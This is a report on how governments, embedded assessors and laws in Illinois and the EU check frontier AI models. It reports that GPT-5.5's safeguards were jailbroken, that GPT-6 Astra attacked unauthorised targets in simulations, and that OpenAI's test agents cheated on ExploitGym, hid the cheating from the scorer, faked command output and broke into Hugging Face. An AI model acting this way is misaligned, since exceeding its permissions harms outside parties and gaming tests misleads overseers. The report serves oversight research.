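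Estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the leading American models differ. CAISI put the gap at about eight months, and the model did worse on CAISI's private tests than DeepSeek's own report suggested, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's estimate was three to six months. AISI put the gap at five months. All three could be right about what they measured, since AISI's figure was for hacking alone, while CAISI's also covered software, mathematics, science and abstract reasoning.

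Political control has more visibly affected what CAISI publishes and when. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results "languished" for months while Commerce Department leaders hesitated. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the administration told CAISI in June 2026 to pause public reports on its model reviews. The GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 reports still came out the following month. Both evaluated Chinese models and used American models mainly as the standard of comparison, so they could give readers a one-sided picture of the industry even if every number is accurate.

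### The dispute over GPT-5.5

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, after AISI had tested it. AISI found that it was the most capable model in the world on individual hacking tasks and could complete the 32-step attack on a company network. Anthropic had kept a similarly capable model, Mythos Preview, from the public. OpenAI instead sold GPT-5.5 to everyone and relied on safeguards to block dangerous requests, with exceptions for vetted security professionals.

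AISI also tested those safeguards, and within six hours its experts had found a universal jailbreak, a way of writing requests that gets past the safeguards across many kinds of question. OpenAI said it then fixed the problem, and that outside testers it had engaged confirmed that the final version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak for hacking. But AISI could not properly test the final version, so the only public evidence that the fix worked was OpenAI's own account.

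Transformer argued that a private company should no longer make this decision alone. It acknowledged that the repaired safeguards might be sound, and that OpenAI also monitors requests and bans suspicious users. OpenAI's assurance is weak because blocking known jailbreaks is much easier than blocking new ones, and AISI's first test showed that a skilled team could find a new one within a working day. A second attempt of similar length on the final version would have been better evidence, even if it failed, than a list of old attacks that no longer worked.

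OpenAI changed its safeguards in response to AISI's test. But OpenAI had no duty to follow AISI's advice or let it repeat the test, so the test could affect the release only if OpenAI chose to wait.

### What has changed since April

AISI's public reports have become more critical of the models it tests. On September 28, 2026, it published *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, based on tests run before the model's public release. AISI asked GPT-6 Astra only to complete a hacking evaluation, while other AI models simulated the outside world. The model attacked targets it had no permission to touch, more often than GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol had. AISI had switched off the filters meant to block such attacks, so the results show what the model attempts without them, which may be worse than what customers would see.

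On December 1 AISI published results for a harder simulated network, Zero Energy. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the network's designers put it through a security review and planted no deliberate way in. With its safeguards off, GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026), which implies, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78%. OpenAI had already launched the model in November. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organizations to reassess their own defenses, which they can do whether or not an AI company has safeguards in place.

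An early test can also understate what a model will be able to do. After publishing its first results for Mythos Preview, AISI received a later version of the model and found it better at hacking. That version was the first model to complete both of the simulated networks the institute had at the time.

The US government can restrict a model by other means. In June 2026, Martin reports, it ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos. The order relied on export controls, which CAISI does not administer.

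CAISI has moved closer to the White House. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report that three senior CAISI officials would move there and answer to the president's science and cyber advisers. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had begun reporting informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politicians could now alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others hope for more attention and perhaps more money, ABC News reports. The arrangement may also allow more influence over releases. Members of Congress have been asking since August why the center stopped publishing its safety reports. Without those reports, outsiders can't use its findings to judge its independence.

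### Designing a test and running it

Smaller countries have tried to share the work. The ten-member International Network of AI Safety Institutes published three joint tests in 2024 and 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined each member's role in these tests, along with twelve AI evaluation projects concerning Africa, two of which were Kenya's contributions to the joint tests.

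The study distinguishes two kinds of control. Design authority means deciding what to test, what counts as harm and how to score the answers. Infrastructure authority means controlling the computers, data, money and access to models that the test needs. A team that writes excellent questions but depends on others for these resources can't repeat its test on a new model without their agreement.

| Who designed the evaluation | Who controlled the infrastructure | Projects | Independence of African participants |
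|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders, or outsiders with Kenya | Outsiders | 4 | None or minimal in two; not assessed in two |
| African team | Outsiders | 3 | Partial |
| African team | Nobody, because the team ran no models | 2 | Full only for written analysis |
| African team | Shared | 1 | Partial |
| African team | African team | 2 | High |

Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. Their coding also involves judgment. They treat a charity's grant as the team's own resource but a technology company's free computing credits as only partly so, because the company can withdraw them. Twelve projects chosen from published documents cannot show how common each arrangement is.

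The projects still show what resources independent work requires. Sunbird AI in Uganda, one of the two highly independent teams, used about 20 hours of computing on advanced chips for one of its studies. The other team built SAfriSenti, a South African language test, without outside funding, using university hardware and some rented computing. A Spanish-led study of ultrasound scans from five African countries ran on a single consumer graphics card, so a lack of hardware clearly does not explain why no African institution designed it or did the analysis. None of the twelve projects had documented access to a model before release, or to the internal workings of a closed one.

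Kenya's role in the joint tests grew over time. In the exercise published in February 2025, Singapore ran all the tests for ten languages on its own platform, while Kenyan staff graded the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis of them. In the July exercise, on AI agents, Kenya was one of only two countries outside the lead group to contribute new tasks. Its tasks covered fraud, phishing and impersonation. The lead institutes ran these tasks and scored them with their own tools, and there is no record of Kenya running a model in any of the exercises.

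National income doesn't fully explain this, because there is no record of Canada running a model either. The documents don't show whether the two countries wanted a larger role. Kenya's institute has permanent staff and a multi-year mandate, but the public record shows no computers of its own for the work.

The division of labor may have affected quality. In the July exercise, automatic scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India was not a member, and Kenyan staff, who could best have spotted errors in Kiswahili, did not control the scoring tools. Adan and colleagues do not claim that this arrangement caused the failures, but they recommend that each participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of a joint test.

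AISI designed its own attack on the safeguards of GPT-5.5, a closed model, but OpenAI controlled the system, and AISI could not repeat the attack on the version that went on sale.

### The EU AI Office

The European Union's AI Office has a legal right of access that CAISI and AISI lack. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the office evaluate a general-purpose model if the company's documents don't show whether the model complies with the law, or if the office needs to investigate a serious risk. The office can request access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means, and can appoint independent experts to do the testing. Since August 2026 the office's parent body, the European Commission, has been able to fine companies that refuse.

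The office has a modest record in the joint tests. It ran models in the July 2025 exercise, and Adan and colleagues use it as their example of an institute that carries out tests others have designed. In a case like GPT-5.5, the office could demand access to the final safeguards instead of relying on the company's goodwill. It would then need people who can find a jailbreak in six hours, and running other institutes' tests is weak evidence that it has them.

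## Outside assessors working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In 2026 a few outside assessors got more access than most government testers, though they had no legal right to it. They worked in Anthropic's and OpenAI's offices and read internal records by agreement with the companies. The companies decide what the assessors see and can remove confidential information from the assessors' reports.

### The Hugging Face inquiry

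In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI did not know about the break-in at the time, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). It later asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study the agents' behavior.

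Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to beSpacific (2026), which reprinted the opening of their report. They worked on seven questions agreed with the company and took no payment. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and arranged conversations with staff. The researchers could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI had not released, and OpenAI had the right to redact their report.

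In ExploitGym, an agent proves that it has broken into a program by finding a hidden code called a flag. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes how one agent decided it could not solve its task legitimately and set up a message board on July 8. Within hours, more than 50 agents had posted there, and they soon worked out how the test generated its flags, which let them cheat on any task.

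The agents wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would fail them for obvious cheating, so they spent days making their cheats look legitimate. Some swapped the program they had to attack for an easier one. Others ended their own runs to find out how the scorer worked. About 1,200 agents used the board during the week, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, most often to learn more about the scorer.

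The transcripts are strong evidence of what the agents did and what reasons they wrote down, but at least 96 of them contained command output that an agent had faked. The fakes the researchers found were all easy to notice, and the researchers saw no case in which an agent had altered the original records. They also could not have read every transcript closely during their six days on site, because three people reading for eight hours a day would have had less than seven minutes for each one.

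Without access to the main model, the researchers could not rerun the situation with a different scorer or instruction to see what caused the behavior. Apollo Research needed that kind of control for its experiment on o3, which showed that editing the model's reasoning changed how often it broke rules.

The larger limits came from the scope, because OpenAI asked only for an account of July 7 to 13. The company says that agents had been using unauthorized message boards during training since May, and that the compromise of its own infrastructure continued after July 13. The inquiry therefore could not establish whether OpenAI should have noticed the problem weeks earlier. It also did not cover how well the company's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, or whether the planned fixes were adequate.

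The researchers also did not verify OpenAI's own 37-page report, which they had not seen before it was published. OpenAI said that the inquiry had informed its analysis, and that it had hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. The researchers' 91-page report supports the account of the agents' behavior, but the rest of the account relies on OpenAI and its advisers.

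The researchers stated that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* objected that the terms were extremely restrictive and wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates plane crashes. Greenblatt, one of the three researchers, called OpenAI's cooperation an excellent precedent. OpenAI was generous to cooperate, since it had no duty to admit anyone, but investigators who can study only one week of events would have trouble explaining an incident.

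### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team this access. According to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), the team has six members and Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions.

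Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture. It was in early discussions with other organizations, including Hugging Face. Anthropic uses evaluators because it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, since some of the information would help criminals or competitors. An evaluator can read that information and publish a reasoned conclusion.

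Under Anthropic's rules, evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no payment from Anthropic, but Accenture does. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Accenture is a large firm and may not depend on the fees, but it will want to keep the contract. It also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so a damaging report on a leading model could hurt that work.

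The first large result came from METR. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR kept the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff at Anthropic from mid-August until October 29 to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI.

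METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Estimate | Recent rate divided by earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main calculation | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analyzing Anthropic's data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Calculation that includes other developers' models | 1.4 |

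METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but left out the restriction to well-specified tasks. The restriction matters because models can do much worse on open-ended work, as Epoch AI found when it gave them its own staff's tasks.

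Readers can check little of this for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that could help competitors move faster. METR could share its main conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and list which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

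*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR also did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Most of the work took place before Anthropic announced employee-like access in mid-October, so later assessments may go deeper.

The access produced one finding that nobody outside could have made. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR could read the private version of the same report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that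 "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

Anthropic's public statement was literally true, much as OpenAI's first score for o3 was a real score, but METR showed that the statement left readers with a less accurate picture than the company had. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

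These conclusions partly answer *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), which argued in September that METR was too close to the company and too small, and that it had no authority. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. The November reports show that METR will contradict Anthropic in public, but the objection about authority remains, because METR cannot make Anthropic act on a finding and Anthropic can end the arrangement.

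### OpenAI's four pilots

On September 12 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to his company as well. The case for such access had grown stronger since the summer. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. METR had tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, but Sol accounted for only about 5% of the agents' activity in the incident, and the main model was one OpenAI used internally.

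OpenAI announced its first four assessors on November 16 in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They have different tasks.

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are studying whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice. OpenAI wants them to assess four claims: that training did not reward such behavior, that strong tests do not bring it out, that it has not happened in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.
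- METR is looking for misbehavior that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed in its largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Within that run, METR sets its own priorities. The two sides have provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of the monitors themselves.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, is reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model games its score instead of doing the task.
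- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal activity of models, is helping OpenAI to monitor and debug training.

Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. The project is notable as engineering because, as recently as January, outsiders had not tried white-box testing on a closed commercial model. But it is less useful as independent assessment than the other three pilots, because its main readers are the people whose work it examines.

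Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed published terms. Transluce staff work on site for six weeks from early December, using OpenAI's devices. OpenAI approves each person in advance and can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. OpenAI pays for the computing but does not pay Transluce.

Transluce can ask for more access during its work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Disagreements go to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to executives, and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also approach the committee directly. The committee, which sits above the company's management, will receive the unredacted report, including evidence the public will not see.

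The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If the Hugging Face researchers had worked under this rule, they could not have published most of what they found, because an internal model did most of the damage.

Apollo cannot publish what an OpenAI employee says in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring program was off for a weekend. If the computer logs show the gap, Apollo can report it. If no log survives, Apollo has to ask OpenAI for a formal statement, known as an attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but cannot repeat what the engineer said.

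The rule protects OpenAI from misunderstandings and rumors, which an assessor should want to check anyway. But interviews are most useful for learning about things that left no record, and the rule gives OpenAI the most control over those. Journalists and accident investigators usually solve this problem by finding a second witness. Whether a second employee would count as independent proof for Apollo depends on how OpenAI interprets the rule.

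*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, a principle it set out in September. Such delays are common in computer security because an early report could help attackers. Delaying publication makes more sense for a flaw in a safeguard than for a finding that a model deceives its users, who would benefit from knowing immediately.

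The table compares the four arrangements whose terms are clearest.

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Agents' behavior in the Hugging Face attack | Whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's research | Whether models secretly work against their developer | OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Length | Six days on site | 11 weeks | Four months | Six weeks |
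| Access | About 1,300 transcripts; conversations with staff | Private risk report; internal data; about 15 interviews | Selected models, including unreleased ones; training and monitoring records; approved staff | A handful of models, at least one internal; selected tests and transcripts |
| Company's control over the report | Could redact | Can redact non-public information | Can request redaction of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable | Can request redaction of non-public information |
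| Other limits on publication | Covers only one week of events | None announced | Employees' statements need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | No results on internal-only models |

In all four cases the assessors can tell readers how the restrictions affected their work. Transluce will also list what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. This is an improvement on METR's June test of GPT-5.6 Sol, when OpenAI could have blocked some conclusions. It also gives the company a reason not to refuse access, because readers will wonder what it did not want the assessor to see.

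### A scoped pilot and a broader promise

OpenAI's critics compare these terms with Altman's pledge. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two groups seem able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If any other employee approaches Apollo's staff, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance.

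Apollo has become openly critical. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the project in November and called the right to explain its limits essential. By December 4, Apollo considered the access too narrow for a credible embedded assessment, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*. Alex Meinke, who leads Apollo's research, said OpenAI understood the job to cover only "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale think Apollo may be unable to reach a definitive finding.

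Access to records is probably a bigger constraint than time. If its six people work full time, Apollo will spend roughly 100 person-weeks at OpenAI, nearly four times what METR spent at Anthropic. But extra weeks cannot make up for missing records. To establish that models have not tried to subvert controls during internal use, Apollo needs a fair sample of that use. If OpenAI chooses a small part of one model's history for Apollo to examine, finding no attempts there would be weak evidence about the rest.

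OpenAI defends its approach by saying that embedded assessment is new and has no standards yet. It told NPR that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees not yet on the approved list and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for assessing safety claims. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled its details.

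Starting with a small pilot is a reasonable way to test security and working arrangements, given the risk of leaks. That risk would also have been a good reason not to promise employee-like access in the first place. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with voluntarily choosing credible partners, but notes that its announcement linked the program to the less demanding White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

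Assessors would need more than the access OpenAI promised. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned before the pilot that such work might achieve little if the evaluators had too few resources or the company gave their findings little weight. The published terms do not oblige OpenAI to delay or change a model because of an assessor's findings.

### The October dismissals

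Relations between OpenAI's staff and outside evaluators were already tense when the pilots began. On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

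The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

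In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) treats the dismissals as evidence that companies cannot be trusted to police themselves. Koch helps whistleblowers at AI companies, so he is not neutral in the dispute. Outsiders cannot judge who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what OpenAI's policies allowed. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while doing something useful for safety.

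The effect on assessors is the same whoever is right. An employee with a worrying story about a model now knows that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute that involved talking to an evaluator. OpenAI's approved list might reassure some of these employees because it makes clear who can talk. But it would worry those not on it, because Apollo would have to tell OpenAI that they had made contact before hearing their story. Giving every employee a confidential way to reach the Safety and Security Committee would reduce the problem.

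### Whether access amounts to evidence

Brookings, a research institute in Washington, makes the most direct objection to these programs, that access is not evidence. The Hugging Face incident supports this objection, because OpenAI's staff had as much access as anyone could and still did not know that their agents were attacking another company. An outside assessor with the same access could miss such an attack too.

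The objection is weaker against METR's work at Anthropic. METR read the private risk report, which gave it evidence that the public wording was less informative than it could have been, and published that conclusion.

However, the public can't see most of the evidence behind METR's main estimate. A reader who wants to know whether Anthropic's progress has doubled can learn the range of estimates and which kinds of evidence are missing, but has to trust METR's judgment on the rest. The Hugging Face inquiry lasted six days instead of 11 weeks, but it gave the public much more to examine because OpenAI removed little that mattered. Deeper access can leave the public with less to check, since the most informative records are often the ones a company most wants to keep secret.

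People rely on some conclusions whose evidence they cannot see, as when investors trust audited accounts without reading a company's invoices. But financial auditors work to a common standard and can be sued if they are careless, and neither is yet true of embedded assessors. Transluce plans to record its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which will help readers compare assessments. However, a standard for working conditions does not specify how much evidence an assessor needs before declaring a model safe.

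Having a second assessor review the same private evidence would be a stronger check. METR wrote that much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them. If another group reached a similar estimate without first seeing METR's, readers would have more reason to believe it, even if every number stayed secret.

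### What a buyer can learn

Most of this work examines whether a model does what its developer intends (alignment) and whether the company would catch it if it did not (safeguards). Much of it involves models that are not for sale. Law firms and hospitals will not learn from Apollo's pilot how often an AI assistant misreads a judgment or how many sepsis cases an alarm would miss.

Some findings do bear on capability. The Hugging Face attack is unusually strong evidence of what AI agents can do, because they broke into a real company's systems. It also shows how a capability score can mislead. Anyone who looked only at the captured flags, without reading the transcripts, would have credited agents with solving exercises on which they had cheated. Transluce's review of OpenAI's tests for reward hacking may help buyers for the same reason. A customer who uses a model to write code needs to know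 whether it tends to fake a passing test. Transluce can publish results only for released models, but those are the ones customers use.

METR's estimate for Anthropic helps show how quickly a comparison of products goes out of date. If models improve 1.9 times as fast as before, a year's worth of progress at the old rate takes a little over six months. At 1.4 times, the figure METR got when it included other developers' models, it takes nearly nine. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR could not say which was right, but the second would matter a good deal to a buyer, because it would mean that published rankings make Claude look worse than it is in use.

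Embedded assessors could help buyers much more if companies gave them a different task. They could check whether test questions appeared in a model's training data, which none of the thirteen developers in the 2025 transparency index disclosed. They could also count how many versions a company tried before publishing its best score, and confirm that it sells the version it tested. A few people could do this for each major release and publish the answers without revealing how the company trained the model.

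## Laws and pledges that call for outside audits

Anthropic and OpenAI give outside assessors access by agreement, and either company could stop. Illinois and the European Union have written rules meant to make outside checks routine. From 2028, an Illinois law will require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to having outsiders test their most capable models before release.

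An Illinois auditor will check whether a company kept its own safety promises, while an evaluator under the EU Code checks what a model can do. A company could do well on one check and badly on the other, for example by fully following a weak safety plan.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois became the first state to mandate outside audits of AI developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the law is formally called, applies the audit duty to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous year. A company that builds a legal assistant or a sepsis alarm on somebody else's model is not covered,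 however large it is.

Each covered company must publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Each company sets its own thresholds for when a capability becomes dangerous.

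The auditor checks whether the company has complied with this part of the law, which includes a duty to follow its own framework. Suppose a framework promises that two outside teams will test each new model's hacking ability. The auditor would look for the contracts, the test results and the record of the decision to release, but would not have to test the model's hacking ability. If only one team did the work, the auditor would have to describe the lapse if it was material, give the company's reason for it and recommend any improvements. A framework must describe the company's approach to outside testing, but the law sets no minimum amount, so a company could promise and do little outside testing and still comply.

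The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the law. The company can require the auditor to read them on its premises, take no copies and sign a confidentiality agreement. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The company can pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result.

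Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish it with a short summary. It can first remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, as long as it describes what kind of material it removed and why. The company also sends this redacted version to the state's emergency management agency and to the attorney general, who enforces the law and therefore starts with a report the company has edited.

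A company that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue. For a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion, the largest first penalty would be 0.01% of that revenue, so bad publicity from a critical audit would probably worry it more.

Illinois lawmakers softened their AI accountability bill before passing it. They clarified the auditor's qualifications and the protection of company secrets after hearing concerns from Anthropic and others, and moved the start date from 2027 to 2028, according to *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*.

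### Outside testing under the EU Code

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out safety rules for models that could cause large-scale harm. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the rules cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold.

Before releasing such a model, a company that has signed the Code must assess at least four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. Besides testing the model itself, the company must have independent outside evaluators test it, with two exceptions.

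The first exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed or already on sale when the Code came out in July 2025. The company has to show three things:

- It foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the old one on a set of quick benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
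- No known difference in design, behavior or safeguards would make the new model materially riskier.

A cheaper, weaker version of an existing model would easily qualify to skip outside testing. But the company runs the benchmarks and decides which gains are minor, so its own results determine whether outside testing is required. It must justify the decision in a report to the EU's AI Office. The Code is also unclear about whether a model that skipped outside testing can serve as the reference for the next one. If it can, a series of small gains could add up to a large one that no outsider has examined.

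The second exception applies when a company searches early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and can't find one. The company can then release the model, but must account for the extra uncertainty when it judges whether the risk is acceptable.

Under the Code, evaluators must get "adequate" access, information, time and computing power. The Code lists what this can include, such as a version of the model with the fewest safeguards, the model's written reasoning and its internal activity, but adds "as appropriate". An evaluator might want the internal activity to check whether the model has identified a task as a likely test, while the company might consider ordinary queries sufficient. The Code provides no way to settle such a disagreement before release. The access levels AL1 to AL3 are one attempt to fill this gap. Of the Code's four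 requirements, only time is reasonably definite, at 20 business days for most tests. In its report to the AI Office, the company must also describe the access it gave, and the Office can object afterwards.

The Code also applies after a model's release. Companies must then give some outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale, including its reasoning, and to a version with fewer safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. They promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days. These protections are close to the safe harbor that AI researchers requested in 2024, but they cover research on large-scale risks, not a law firm's comparison of two products.

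The Code does not require an outside audit of whether a company follows its safety framework. The company checks that itself, at least once a year.

### How the EU enforces its rules

Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that declines has to show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act, which is binding. The list of signatories in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI are not on the list.

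According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million for breaking the Act. For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, 3% is $300 million, which is 300 times the maximum penalty for a first violation in Illinois.

So far the Commission has mainly asked for information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). They cover security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models (Constantin, 2026, *AI must remain under human direction*). OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents about the incidents in which their agents broke into other organizations, but the office judged the documents insufficient. In November the Commission asked both companies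 for more information, including the number of incidents and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

These incidents may also show a limit of the Act, which might not cover models that escape from a test. In Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), Constantin writes that some lawyers argue a research exemption puts testing outside the Act's reach. If they are right, the Commission could have trouble acting on the Hugging Face break-in, which began in a test and mostly involved a model OpenAI had not released. The Code covers development before release, but only for companies that have signed it. Illinois law is clearer, because it requires companies' frameworks to address risks from internal use of their models.

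Civil society groups and researchers complained in an open letter that the EU AI Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. Uuk reports that they want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including how much computing power a company used and how its models scored on tests. The AI Office already has the legal power to run such tests itself.

### What a buyer could use

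Both checks concern disasters, and a model that poses no risk of disaster can still perform poorly. Neither check would have revealed that a legal assistant cites the wrong cases or that a sepsis alarm misses most patients with sepsis.

A buyer will probably get more from the Illinois audit, because the company has to publish the report. A hospital group about to sign a five-year contract could learn whether the vendor does what it says and whether anyone inside has the authority to enforce its rules. But the audit comes after release and may not cover the current product. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and its successor within about two months of each other in 2026, so a customer could adopt and replace a model between two annual audits.

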